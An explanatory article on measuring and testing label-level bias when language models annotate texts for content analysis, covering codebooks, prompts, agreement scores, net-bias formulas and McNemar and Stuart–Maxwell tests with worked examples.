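# Label bias in language models used as content annotators, analysed case by case

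## How language models are used to label text

Content analysis is a research method that turns a collection of texts into numbers. Researchers answer the same question about every text by choosing from a fixed set of labels, then count the labels. A political scientist might record whether each of 50,000 newspaper articles reports a protest. A ministry might record which objections appear in the letters it has received about a bill. The labels go into a table with one row per text, and researchers calculate the published results from that table, such as that 12% of the articles report a protest or that regional papers carry proportionally more such reports than national ones.

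For most of the method's history, the people who assigned labels, called annotators, were research assistants, students, or online workers paid by the task. Since 2023, many projects have instead used large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can label tens of thousands of short texts in hours, often for a few dollars. It also makes mistakes, which may not cancel out. A model that applies the label "protest" too readily will overestimate the share of protest articles, and labelling a million more articles won't correct the estimate. The same model may err in the opposite direction on another question.

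### Codebook and prompt

A codebook contains the written definitions and rules that annotators use to choose a label. A codebook for protests, for example, specifies whether to count a strike, one person with a placard or an online petition. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared four codebooks from real projects, whose definitions of a protest range from about 40 words to more than 700. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes strikes, online protests and any event at which the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes both online and violent protests. So a sentence such as "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" has different correct labels under different codebooks. Halterman and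 Keith do not rank the definitions by accuracy, because each project wrote its own for its own purpose.

When the annotator is a model, the codebook goes into the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives along with each text. Here is an invented prompt for the protest question:

> A protest is a public, in-person gathering of three or more people who voice dissent without violence. Strikes and online campaigns do not count. Does the article below report a protest? Answer with one word, yes or no.
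>
> Article: About forty nurses stood outside the town hall on Tuesday with placards against the closure of the night clinic.

The model returns the word "yes", and a script writes it into the table and puts the next article into the same prompt. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and that the label is a likely continuation of the prompt. A likely label can still be wrong. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the model nearly always returns the same label for the same input.

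Real prompts are often this short. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) sorted comments about academic papers into five categories with a prompt that defined each category in one sentence and asked for only the label. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected 2,143 papers that eight leading social science journals published between 2022 and September 2025, and found 50 tasks in which researchers had prompted a model to measure a social concept. In 29 of the 50, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Only four prompts had detailed rules on what to include and exclude.

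### Scoring a model on 1,000 texts

To see how well a model does, researchers have people label some of the texts by the same codebook. These are the reference labels; many papers call them "gold" labels or "ground truth". The texts that have both a reference label and a model label form the validation sample, and a confusion matrix counts how the two sets of labels line up. Suppose 1,000 articles give these invented figures:

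| | Model: protest | Model: no protest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: protest** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Reference: no protest** | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of texts that carry a label. By the reference labels the prevalence of protest articles is 10%; by the model's labels it is 14%. The usual scores all come from the same four cells:

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
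|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts on which the two labels match | (80 + 840) / 1,000 = 92% |
| Precision | Share of the model's "protest" labels that match the reference | 80 / 140 = 57% |
| Recall | Share of the reference "protest" texts that the model also labels "protest" | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.571 × 0.800 / (0.571 + 0.800) = 0.67 |
| False positive rate | Among texts without the label, the share to which the model gives it | 60 / 900 = 6.7% |
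| False negative rate | Among texts with the label, the share from which the model withholds it | 20 / 100 = 20% |

The model's accuracy is 92%, but an annotator that answered "no protest" every time would reach 90%, because nine articles in ten report no protest. F1 is much lower than accuracy because it leaves out the 840 articles that the model correctly labelled "no protest". The model makes three false positives for every false negative, even though its false positive rate is a third of its false negative rate, because there are nine times as many articles without a protest as with one.

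Chance-corrected scores deal with the annotator that never reads. The commonest is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two annotators would reach if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

By chance, the reference coders and the model would both choose "protest" for 0.10 × 0.14 = 1.4% of the articles and both choose "no protest" for 0.90 × 0.86 = 77.4%, so $p_e$ is 0.788. Kappa is then (0.920 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) = 0.62. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotator that always gives the same answer scores 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can be used with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It is also 0.62 here.

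Real results show the same gap between accuracy and F1. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, had GPT-4 answer 27 yes-or-no questions from published social science studies. Its median accuracy was 0.85 and its median F1 was 0.71. On nine questions, precision or recall fell below 0.5. GPT-4 is now an old model, but accuracy overstates how well a newer model does on a rare label just as much.

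With more than two labels, researchers compute precision and recall for each label separately, and the two can differ widely. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a model sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand without seeing the model's labels, and 194 conversations remained after the ambiguous ones were removed. For "expressing", the model had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35, meaning that it found most of the conversations that belonged under that label, but roughly two in three of those it put there belonged elsewhere. The researchers attribute this to people often talking about themselves while asking for something. Both figures are rough because the 194 conversations were spread over three labels, but the gap between them is large.

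### What the reference labels are worth

Every score above measures agreement with the reference labels, which can be wrong. Fang and colleagues warn that even carefully labelled sets contain mistakes. Trained readers also disagree without being careless, as they did in a test of Consult, a tool that the UK government built to sort the public's replies to official consultations into themes. DSIT's *Consult*, a record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, describes the test. Two policy advisers each reviewed 200 replies to each of three questions, and a senior adviser then supplied the reference labels. The two advisers matched the senior adviser on 70% to 73% of the themes, and each other on only 62%. The model, GPT-4o, matched the senior adviser on 62%. These scores might have been different if someone else had supplied the reference labels.

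*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether chatbot conversations had completed the user's task. Two researchers checked the same 300 conversations. The model agreed with the first researcher 52% of the time (kappa 0.29) and with the second 39% (kappa 0.12). Much of the disagreement between the two researchers was over conversations with no task, such as a user typing "Hi" and getting a greeting back, which one researcher called completed and the other did not. The sample held equal numbers of each of the model's three labels, unlike the full collection. When the researchers reweighted the sample to match the full collection, the model's estimated agreement rose to 72% with the first researcher and 81% with the second.

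Pangakis and Wolken treat human labels as the truth for the practical reason that the labels in their 27 tasks had passed peer review. Haman instead used three leading models to set the reference, keeping only posts on which all three agreed, and calls the result a high-consensus standard, not objective truth. Both choices are defensible. A researcher who has written a codebook needs to know whether the model follows it, and trained people who know the codebook are usually the best available check. But a model error always means, in the first instance, that the model's label differs from the reference.

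### How the practice spread

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made the early case for model annotators in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They trained political science students to label 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation on social media. Then they gave the same codebook to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The model was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average. Each of the model's labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the crowd price.

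The finding is narrower than the title suggests, because accuracy here means agreement with the students, and Gilardi and colleagues counted only texts on which two students had given the same label, which excludes many of the hard ones. They also reported that two runs of the model gave the same label 91% of the time, or 97% at a lower temperature, compared with 79% for two students. These figures measure consistency, so a model that repeated the same mistake on every run would score 100%.

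Researchers quickly adopted language models for annotation. Desai and colleagues found no papers from 2022 that met their criteria, but 27 from 2023 to September 2025. Those papers covered 50 tasks, 47 of which were annotation. Researchers were quicker to recommend the models than to check them. In a 2025 review of 103 papers, cited by Halterman and Keith, 88% of the papers recommended models for annotation.

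The models have improved considerably since then. In Haman's September 2025 runs, the best low-cost models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99% of posts, at a few dollars per 50,000 posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% on the half of the posts that was divided equally among the five labels. The posts were synthetic and the three-model rule had removed the borderline ones, so the result holds for clear cases in one narrow domain.

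Governments now use such tools on a large scale. Horton's *Government-Built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (October 2025) reported that the UK government's Consult tool had grouped more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool because it had two chances to match. The F1 scores, which give a fairer comparison, were 0.79 and 0.82 between the tool and each group, and 0.74 between the two groups. By July 2026 departments were waiting for access, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for a full rollout.

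Researchers have also used models to label conversations with other chatbots. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model sorted conversations by the part of life they concerned. Krippendorff's alpha across its labels and those of two human reviewers was 0.60. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was used to check a research assistant's coding of students' exchanges with ChatGPT. It labelled 49% of the exchanges as augmentation, 26% as automation, 18% as mixed and 7% as other. These prevalence figures depend on how often the model gives each label, rightly or wrongly.

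### The case as the unit

A finding about a model annotator applies to a particular *case*, which is one model using one prompt to answer one question about one collection of texts. Changing any of these can change the scores.

Labelling accuracy varies most visibly with the model. Haman gave 59 models the same prompt and the same 1,000 posts, and agreement with the reference labels ranged from 32% to 99.8%. Accuracy also varies with the texts, even when everything else is fixed. When Gilardi and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo whether a text was about content moderation, its accuracy was 81% on news articles, 70% on tweets from 2020 and 2021, and 59% on tweets from January 2023, many of which concerned the suspension of particular users. The question matters too. In the Consult test, GPT-4o matched the senior adviser about 95% of the time on whether a reply was relevant, about 85% on whether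 it was for or against the proposal, and 62% on its themes. A reply could have several themes, and a partial match did not count.

The model gets its definitions from the prompt. Fang and colleagues asked a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. It scored seven of ten conversations one point higher than the expert did and none lower, for an alpha of 0.22. The model's written reasons showed that it was also giving credit for goals that were measurable and actionable, which the codebook treated separately. After the researchers rewrote the prompt several times, alpha rose to 0.89. Ten conversations are very few, but the errors were systematic and came from the instructions. Other information in the prompt also affects the labels. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, labels improved substantially when the model first received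 a summary of the same user's other conversations.

"Model" here means a particular version with particular settings. Companies update and withdraw the models they host, sometimes without notice, so "ChatGPT" without a version or date does not identify a case. Desai and colleagues found that many of the published studies left out the model version, the exact prompt, or both.

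## What label-level bias is, and what it is not

In the protest example, the model labelled 14% of the articles "protest", and the reference coders labelled 10%. The difference of 4 percentage points is the model's *net bias* on that label, also called label-level bias. It is the share of texts to which the model gives a label minus the share that have it in the reference labels. A positive figure means the model assigns the label too often, and a negative one means it assigns it too rarely. The bias is "net" because each false negative cancels out one false positive.

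Weather forecasters score the same property as a ratio. EUMeTrain's *Frequency Bias (B or FBI)*, a training page for meteorologists, divides the number of "yes" forecasts by the number of times the event occurred, so 1 means unbiased. For labels, this ratio equals recall divided by precision, which for the protest model is 0.80 / 0.571 = 1.4. Two labels can have very different ratios even when their shares are off by the same number of percentage points. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), four chatbots labelled Bengali social media comments and marked 1.85% as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a human-calibrated reference. The ratio was 0.20 for "hateful" and 1.08 for "not hateful", although both were off by 7.35 percentage points.

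### Deriving the formula

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of the label by the reference, $f$ the false positive rate and $m$ the false negative rate. The model's count comes from two places. Among texts that have the label it finds a share $1-m$, which is $\pi(1-m)$ of the whole collection. Among texts that lack the label it wrongly adds a share $f$, which is $(1-\pi)f$ of the collection. The reported share is the sum:

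$$\hat{\pi} = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

Subtracting $\pi$ leaves the net bias:

$$b = (1-\pi)f - \pi m$$

For the protest model, this is 0.90 × 0.067 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04, the same 4 points.

Now take an annotator with both error rates at 10% and give it three questions that differ only in how common the label is:

| True prevalence | Correctly labelled | False positives | Reported share | Net bias |
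|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% | +9 points |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 72% | 2% | 74% | −6 points |

The annotator behaves identically in all three rows. It over-assigns the rare label because 95% of the texts can become false positives and only 5% can become false negatives. The imbalance is reversed for the common label, so the annotator under-assigns it. Someone who had tested only the first question might conclude that this annotator says yes too often, which would be wrong for the third.

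### Where the bias vanishes

Rearranged, the formula is a straight line in prevalence:

$$b = f - (f+m)\pi$$

It falls from $+f$ when no text has the label to $-m$ when every text has it, and crosses zero at

$$\pi^* = \frac{f}{f+m}$$

The annotator over-assigns the label when its true prevalence is below this vanishing point and under-assigns it when prevalence is above. For the protest model the point is 0.067 / 0.267 = 25%. If its error rates stayed the same, the model would label 36% of articles as protest reports in an archive where 40% are. Error rates often change, as gpt-3.5-turbo's uneven accuracy on news articles and tweets showed, so the formula gives only the effect of prevalence.

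At the vanishing point, where a classifier's count is unbiased, false positives and false negatives are equal in number, so precision equals recall. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which they are unequal. A program looks for webshops among 100,000 companies. It misses 100 (1%) of the 10,000 real webshops and wrongly flags 450 (0.5%) of the other 90,000 companies, so it counts 10,350 webshops, which is 3.5% too many.

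Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use precision minus recall as a warning sign. A positive gap suggests under-assignment and a negative one over-assignment. When Llama 3.3 70B sorted news reports of political violence in Pakistan, its precision on government attacks on civilians was 0.85 and its recall 0.46, so it used that label only about half as often as it appears in the reference labels. But Tai and Li drew their sample label by label to represent rare labels well, so the gap describes the bias at the sample's prevalence. If the label were rarer in the full collection, precision would be lower there and the sign of the gap could flip.

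False positives especially distort estimates for very rare labels. Pinterest uses language models to estimate the daily share of views that go to content violating its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe this system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* and use the same bias formula. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a model with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.1% will produce an estimate almost double that. False positives can inflate the estimate to many times the true share because nearly all views go to non-violating content, while false negatives can at worst remove the few violations that exist.

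A model that gives a label more readily makes more false positives and fewer false negatives. This raises the vanishing point $\pi^*$, so the model over-assigns the label across a wider range of questions. On one Pinterest policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.0 percentage points more of the violations than a single human reviewer did, and wrongly flagged 3.3 points more of the harmless content. Claude Opus 4.6 found 14.0 points fewer and wrongly flagged 2.7 points fewer, so it was the more reluctant of the two models. On a second policy, Opus 4.6 found 4.1 points fewer violations than the reviewer but wrongly flagged 2.1 points more of the harmless content, which reluctance can't explain because the model was worse at telling the two kinds of content apart.

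### More than two labels

When a question has several labels, each text that the model moves out of one label lands in another. The calculation needs a matrix of error rates $P$, whose entry $P_{gh}$ is the share of texts with reference label $g$ that the model labels $h$. The reported share of label $h$ adds up what arrives from every reference label:

$$\hat{\pi}_h = \sum_g \pi_g P_{gh}$$

Here is an invented example, with replies to a consultation:

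| | Model: support | Model: oppose | Model: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: support** (50% of replies) | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| **Reference: oppose** (30%) | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| **Reference: neutral** (20%) | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| **Reported share** | 42.5% | 26% | 31.5% |
| **Net bias** | −7.5 points | −4 points | +11.5 points |

The reported share of "support", for example, is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 42.5%. The three biases always sum to zero because the true shares and the reported shares each add up to 100%. So "the model overuses neutral" and "the model underuses support and oppose" are the same finding. The model has its highest recall, 90%, on the label with the largest bias.

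The biases across labels sum to zero only if every text gets exactly one label. When a text can have several labels, as with the themes in the UK government's Consult tool, each label is a separate yes-or-no question, so a model can over-assign all of them.

### How it differs from similar notions

People most often confuse bias with low accuracy. A forecast-verification group at the World Meteorological Organization lists the two as separate attributes of a forecast. For example, two annotators might each label 1,000 texts. The first makes 50 errors, all false positives, and so is 95% accurate with a net bias of +5 percentage points. The second makes 200 errors, half in each direction, and so is 80% accurate with no net bias. The second is better for estimating the overall share of positives, but the first is better for decisions about individual texts.

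Yeste and Rosso (2026) found the same separation in practice in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*. They tested a trained classifier, smaller than a modern language model, that detects appeals to values such as security or achievement in news and party manifestos. When they tuned its cut-offs for the best average F1, it counted 28% too many mentions. When they instead set the cut-offs so that it found each value as often as experts had in a set of labelled sentences, its total on new texts was within 1% of the true count, and its average F1 was the same.

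Random errors average out in most measurement, but they can bias a count of yes-or-no labels. ISO (1994), the international standards body, distinguishes the trueness of a method, meaning how close the average of many results comes to the reference value, from its precision, meaning how close the results come to one another. (This is a different precision from the one in the table of scores.) A thermometer with random errors can have excellent trueness, since each reading may be too high or too low. A yes-or-no label can be wrong in only one direction on a given text because, as Yeste and Rosso point out, a false positive can only happen where the label is absent and a false negative only where it is present. Suppose an annotator reads every text perfectly, then rolls a ten-sided die and reverses its answer whenever the die shows a one. Its errors are random and favour neither answer, but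 its error rates are the 10% and 10% of the earlier table, so it will report 14% when the true figure is 5%. Labelling more texts will make the 14% steadier without bringing it closer to 5%.

A model can also agree with human coders as often as they agree with one another and still be biased. Suppose that, of 100 texts, 20 are clearly about protests, 60 are clearly not, and 20 are borderline. Each human coder labels ten of the borderline texts as protests, effectively at random, and so reports 30% protests. Two coders will agree on about 90 of the 100 texts. A model that labels every borderline text as a protest also agrees with each coder on 90, but it reports 40%. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't reveal this bias either, since it is 0.76 between two coders and 0.78 between the model and a coder.

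*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares how 13 models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, and three doctoral students applied the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven questions where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. This is good evidence that recent models are about as reliable as untrained but attentive coders, but it does not show whether a model resolves the doubtful texts mostly in one direction.

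Label bias is different from instability, which means that labels change when the prompt is reworded. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) asked three sizes of Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024, to sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Reordering the options or reversing the question changed 5% to 25% of the labels, and the larger models' labels changed less. Such changes don't necessarily affect the share of texts that receive a label. If a new wording makes 50 texts in 1,000 lose the label and another 50 gain it, 10% of the labels have changed but the reported share has not. An annotator can also be stable and still biased, for example if it always answers "protest".

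Outside statistics, "bias" usually suggests unfairness to a group of people, but net bias does not imply this. *Bias*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, describes a basketball referee who regularly calls "charging" (a foul by the attacker) when the foul was really "blocking" (a foul by the defender), and does so equally often against both teams. The reviewer considers this referee incompetent but not biased. In the terms used here, the referee has a large net bias on the label "charging" but favours neither team.

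Equal treatment can also produce unequal bias. Suppose that 5% of men's replies to a consultation and 50% of women's replies mention childcare, and that for both sexes an annotator mislabels 10% of the replies that mention it and 10% of those that don't. The annotator will report 14% for men, nearly three times the true figure, and 50% for women, which is correct. A separate problem arises when the errors depend on who is speaking. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) calls this bias "in the technical sense".

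### When large errors cancel

Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 letters about a bill, and 300 of them contain an objection to its cost. A model labelling the letters misses the objection in 105 of the 300, a false negative rate of 35%, and wrongly finds it in 105 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 15%. The model's labels put the share of letters with the objection at 30%, which is exactly right, even though 21% of the labels are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a real case of this in one model's hate-speech labels. Is such an annotator biased?

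The annotator's net bias on the overall share is zero, so a ministry that wants only that number has no reason to correct it.

The answer changes once the ministry splits the letters by sender. Suppose 400 came from organisations, of which 60% object, and 600 from individuals, of which 10% do. Let the error rates be the same for both:

| | Letters | True share | Reported share | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
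| **Organisations** | 400 | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| **Individuals** | 600 | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| **All** | 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The model understates objections among organisations and doubles them among individuals, and the gap between the two shrinks from 50 points to 25. When error rates are equal across groups, the shrinkage follows a simple rule. Write the reported share for each group and subtract one from the other. The false positive term $f$ is the same in both and drops out, leaving

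$$\hat{\pi}_1 - \hat{\pi}_2 = (1 - f - m)(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

which here halves every difference. Yeste and Rosso give an example with a total that is nearly right, 9.5% against a true 10%, while a difference of 8 points between manifestos and news shrinks to 3.6. They also measured the effect. The cut-offs that brought their total within 1% still shrank the differences between documents from different languages by about 40%.

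So the model is unbiased for one purpose and badly biased for another, and both findings hold. The overall bias was zero because of the mix of letters, since this model's bias happens to be zero at 30%. If next year's letters came mostly from organisations, the overall figure would be wrong too.

### Bias without a correct answer

One could object to comparing the model with a reference at all. If two careful coders can read the same text differently and neither is mistaken, calling the model biased assumes a correct share that doesn't exist.

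Philosophers disagree about how much the word "bias" presupposes. Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and allows a neutral sense in which a coin can be biased without anyone being at fault. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against positing that neutral sense. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) offers a rival account that needs no standard, in which a bias is whatever steers a system towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for instance, interprets shaded circles as bumps or hollows as though light came from above. On this account, the model that labelled every borderline text "yes" has a bias even if each label was defensible.

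Johnson's account describes a leaning but does not quantify it. Quantifying it requires a reference value to subtract, and there are several candidates. The simplest is an agreed reference. ISO's definition of trueness refers to a "true or accepted reference value", so a laboratory can measure bias against an accepted standard without claiming that the standard is the truth. A research team can likewise adopt its senior coder's reading of the codebook. Net bias then means bias relative to how that coder applies the rules. This meaning is clear, but the result is of less interest to anyone who would apply the rules differently.

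Another candidate is the population of coders. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats each text as having a probability $p_i$ that a human coder would say yes. The average of these probabilities is the share that a typical coder would report, and with $\hat{y}_i$ equal to 1 when the model says yes and 0 when it says no, the net bias is

$$b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - p_i)$$

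For the 20 borderline texts $p_i$ is 0.5, so the model that labels them all yes has a bias of +10 points over the 100 texts. A single label cannot match a probability of one half, but ten yeses and ten noes across the 20 texts can. The definition works only if the coders are representative of the people whose reading matters, and three doctoral students may not be. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical test of whether the labels on a task look like noisy readings of one shared truth or like each annotator's own view. If they look like each annotator's own view, an average over coders still exists, but it may not match anyone's reading.

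Nakamura and colleagues calculate "ambiguity-aware bounds" by counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes, so they don't have to choose a label for any of them. They designed the bounds for reporting results, but the bounds can also be used to test for bias if the clear texts have trusted labels. In the example, the bounds are 20% and 40%. A model that labels 45% of the texts as a yes must have over-assigned the label on any defensible reading. The model that labels 40% as a yes is within the bounds, so it is 10 points above the typical coder without having given any label that coders would call indefensible. Whether to call it biased depends on whether the study needs a comparison with the bounds or with the typical coder, and researchers have to state which.

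The bounds are much more useful for detecting bias on some questions than on others. Nakamura and colleagues matched one another so often on whether a text contained negative campaigning that all three must have agreed on 98 of the 100 texts. If the two split texts count as ambiguous, the bounds are 2 points apart, and even a small bias would show. All three agreed on only 30 texts when judging whether a text used emotive rhetoric. The bounds are then 70 points apart, and almost any share a model reported would fall between them.

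## How to test for bias on a single question

Testing a model for label bias takes a few hundred texts and someone who knows the codebook. The researcher draws a sample, has people label it without seeing the model's answers, and counts the disagreements in each direction. The researcher then uses those counts to estimate the net bias and its margin of error and to test its significance, and finally reads the errors.

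### Drawing and labelling the sample

The simplest validation sample is a random draw from the whole collection, because the net bias in the sample directly estimates the net bias in the collection. Nakamura and colleagues drew 100 texts this way for each of their 14 studies. Researchers who expect the model to make more errors on some kinds of text can divide the collection into strata and draw at random within each. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025) had GPT-5 sort uses of the verb "consider" in two centuries of American English, then checked a sample stratified by decade and genre. If every stratum contributes texts in proportion to its size, the sample needs no adjustment.

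The sample should exclude texts that the researchers used while writing the prompt. They will have reworded the prompt until the model labelled those texts correctly, so the bias will probably look smaller on them than on other texts.

*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) explains that social scientists who study something rare often use keyword filters, labelling only the texts that contain certain words. A protest article without any of those words cannot enter the sample, and the model may make many of its errors on those articles.

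Coders should label the texts without seeing the model's labels. A coder who sees that the model labelled a borderline article "protest" may go along with it, and the disagreement is then never recorded. If several people label each text, the researchers also need a rule for combining their labels, which they should choose before they see the model's. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, used the majority label of three coders, then checked the results under a looser rule that required only one "yes". The looser rule can only raise the reference prevalence, so a model that over-assigns a label under the majority rule may under-assign it under the looser one.

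### From the table to an interval

Suppose that a coder and a model answer the same yes-or-no question about 400 randomly drawn texts, with these invented results:

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder: yes** | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| **Coder: no** | 30 | 310 | 340 |
| **Total** | 78 | 322 | 400 |

The model says yes to 19.5% of the texts and the coder to 15%, so the net bias is +4.5 percentage points. The 358 texts on which they agree add equally to both counts. Only the 30 texts that the model alone labelled yes, $n_M$, and the 12 that the coder alone labelled yes, $n_C$, make a difference:

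$$\hat{b} = \frac{n_M - n_C}{n} = \frac{30 - 12}{400} = 0.045$$

Another sample of 400 would give a somewhat different figure. Each text contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the sum, and the net bias is the average contribution, so its standard error is that of an average:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_M + n_C - \frac{(n_M - n_C)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{42 - 0.81}}{400} = 0.016$$

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 to 7.6 points. The model almost certainly over-assigns this label, but the data don't show whether it does so slightly or severely.

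The model and the coder read the same texts and mostly agreed about them. Treating 19.5% and 15% as results from two separate samples is an easy mistake that ignores this and makes the interval too wide, at −0.7 to 9.7 points, which includes zero.

The interval can also be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the texts are independent. If 50 of them are copies of a campaign's template letter, the model will probably make the same mistake on all 50. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole campaigns instead of single letters.

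### McNemar's test

If the model and the coder used the label equally often across the whole collection, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other. The 42 disagreements would then behave like 42 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how surprising a split of 30 to 12 would be:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_M - n_C)^2}{n_M + n_C} = \frac{18^2}{42} = 7.7$$

With one degree of freedom, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here the p-value is 0.0055, so a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 180 tries.

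Statistical software offers several versions of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The formula above exceeded its nominal 5% rate of false alarms in 29% of the scenarios, but the highest rate was only 5.37%. The "exact" version, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, always had a rate below 4%, but it missed many real differences as a result. A compromise called the mid-p test never exceeded 5% and was almost as sensitive as the ordinary formula. Fagerland and colleagues recommend it for general use and advise against ever reporting the exact version. For the table above, the mid-p value is 0.0054 and the exact value is 0.0079, so the choice hardly matters here, though it matters more when there are only a few disagreements.

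A significant result doesn't show how large the bias is. The formula doesn't include the 358 agreements, so a 30-to-12 split among 40,000 texts would give the same statistic of 7.7, even though the net bias would be less than 0.05 percentage points.

Nor does a non-significant result show that the model is unbiased. If the 42 disagreements had split evenly, the interval would have run from −3.2 to +3.2 points, and a bias of 3 points would still have been possible. To claim that a model is unbiased for practical purposes, researchers should decide beforehand how much bias they can tolerate, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. The sample size for an interval of $\pm h$ is roughly

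$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2 \times \text{share of texts in disagreement}$$

When the model and the coder disagree on 10% of texts, an interval of ±3 points requires about 430 texts, and an interval of ±1 point requires about 3,800.

### More than two labels

A question with several labels has a net bias for each. Take the consultation replies from earlier, which a model sorted into "support", "oppose" and "neutral", and suppose that the error rates came from a sample of 400:

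| Label | Model only | Coder only | Net bias | 95% interval | McNemar $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Support** | 10 | 40 | −7.5 points | −10.9 to −4.1 | 18.0 |
| **Oppose** | 14 | 30 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.8 | 5.8 |
| **Neutral** | 54 | 8 | +11.5 points | +7.8 to +15.2 | 34.1 |

Each row treats one label as a yes-or-no question. The Stuart–Maxwell test instead checks all the labels at once, against the hypothesis that the model and the coder use every label equally often. It starts from the list $d$ of differences between the two counts for each label. These differences sum to zero, so one label is redundant and drops out. The statistic is

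$$\chi^2 = d^\top V^{-1} d$$

where $V$ is a matrix that reflects how much the differences would vary by chance. As Stata's *symmetry*, a manual page for the statistical program, sets out, each diagonal entry of $V$ counts the disagreements that involve one label. Each entry off the diagonal is minus the number of texts on which one annotator chose the first label of a pair and the other chose the second. With "neutral" left out, the consultation data give

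$$d = \begin{pmatrix} -30 \\ -16 \end{pmatrix}, \quad V = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & -16 \\ -16 & 44 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \chi^2 = 34.9$$

The test has two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of labels, so the 5% threshold is 5.99. Leaving out a different label would give the same result. With only two labels, the formula reduces to McNemar's.

Bhapkar's test has the same purpose but estimates the chance variation slightly differently. Its statistic is $\chi^2/(1-\chi^2/n)$, where $\chi^2$ is the Stuart–Maxwell value, and it comes to 38.2 here. Signorell, who wrote a version of the test for the statistical language R, prefers it because it is more powerful. It tends to reject slightly too often in small samples, but the two tests agree closely in large ones.

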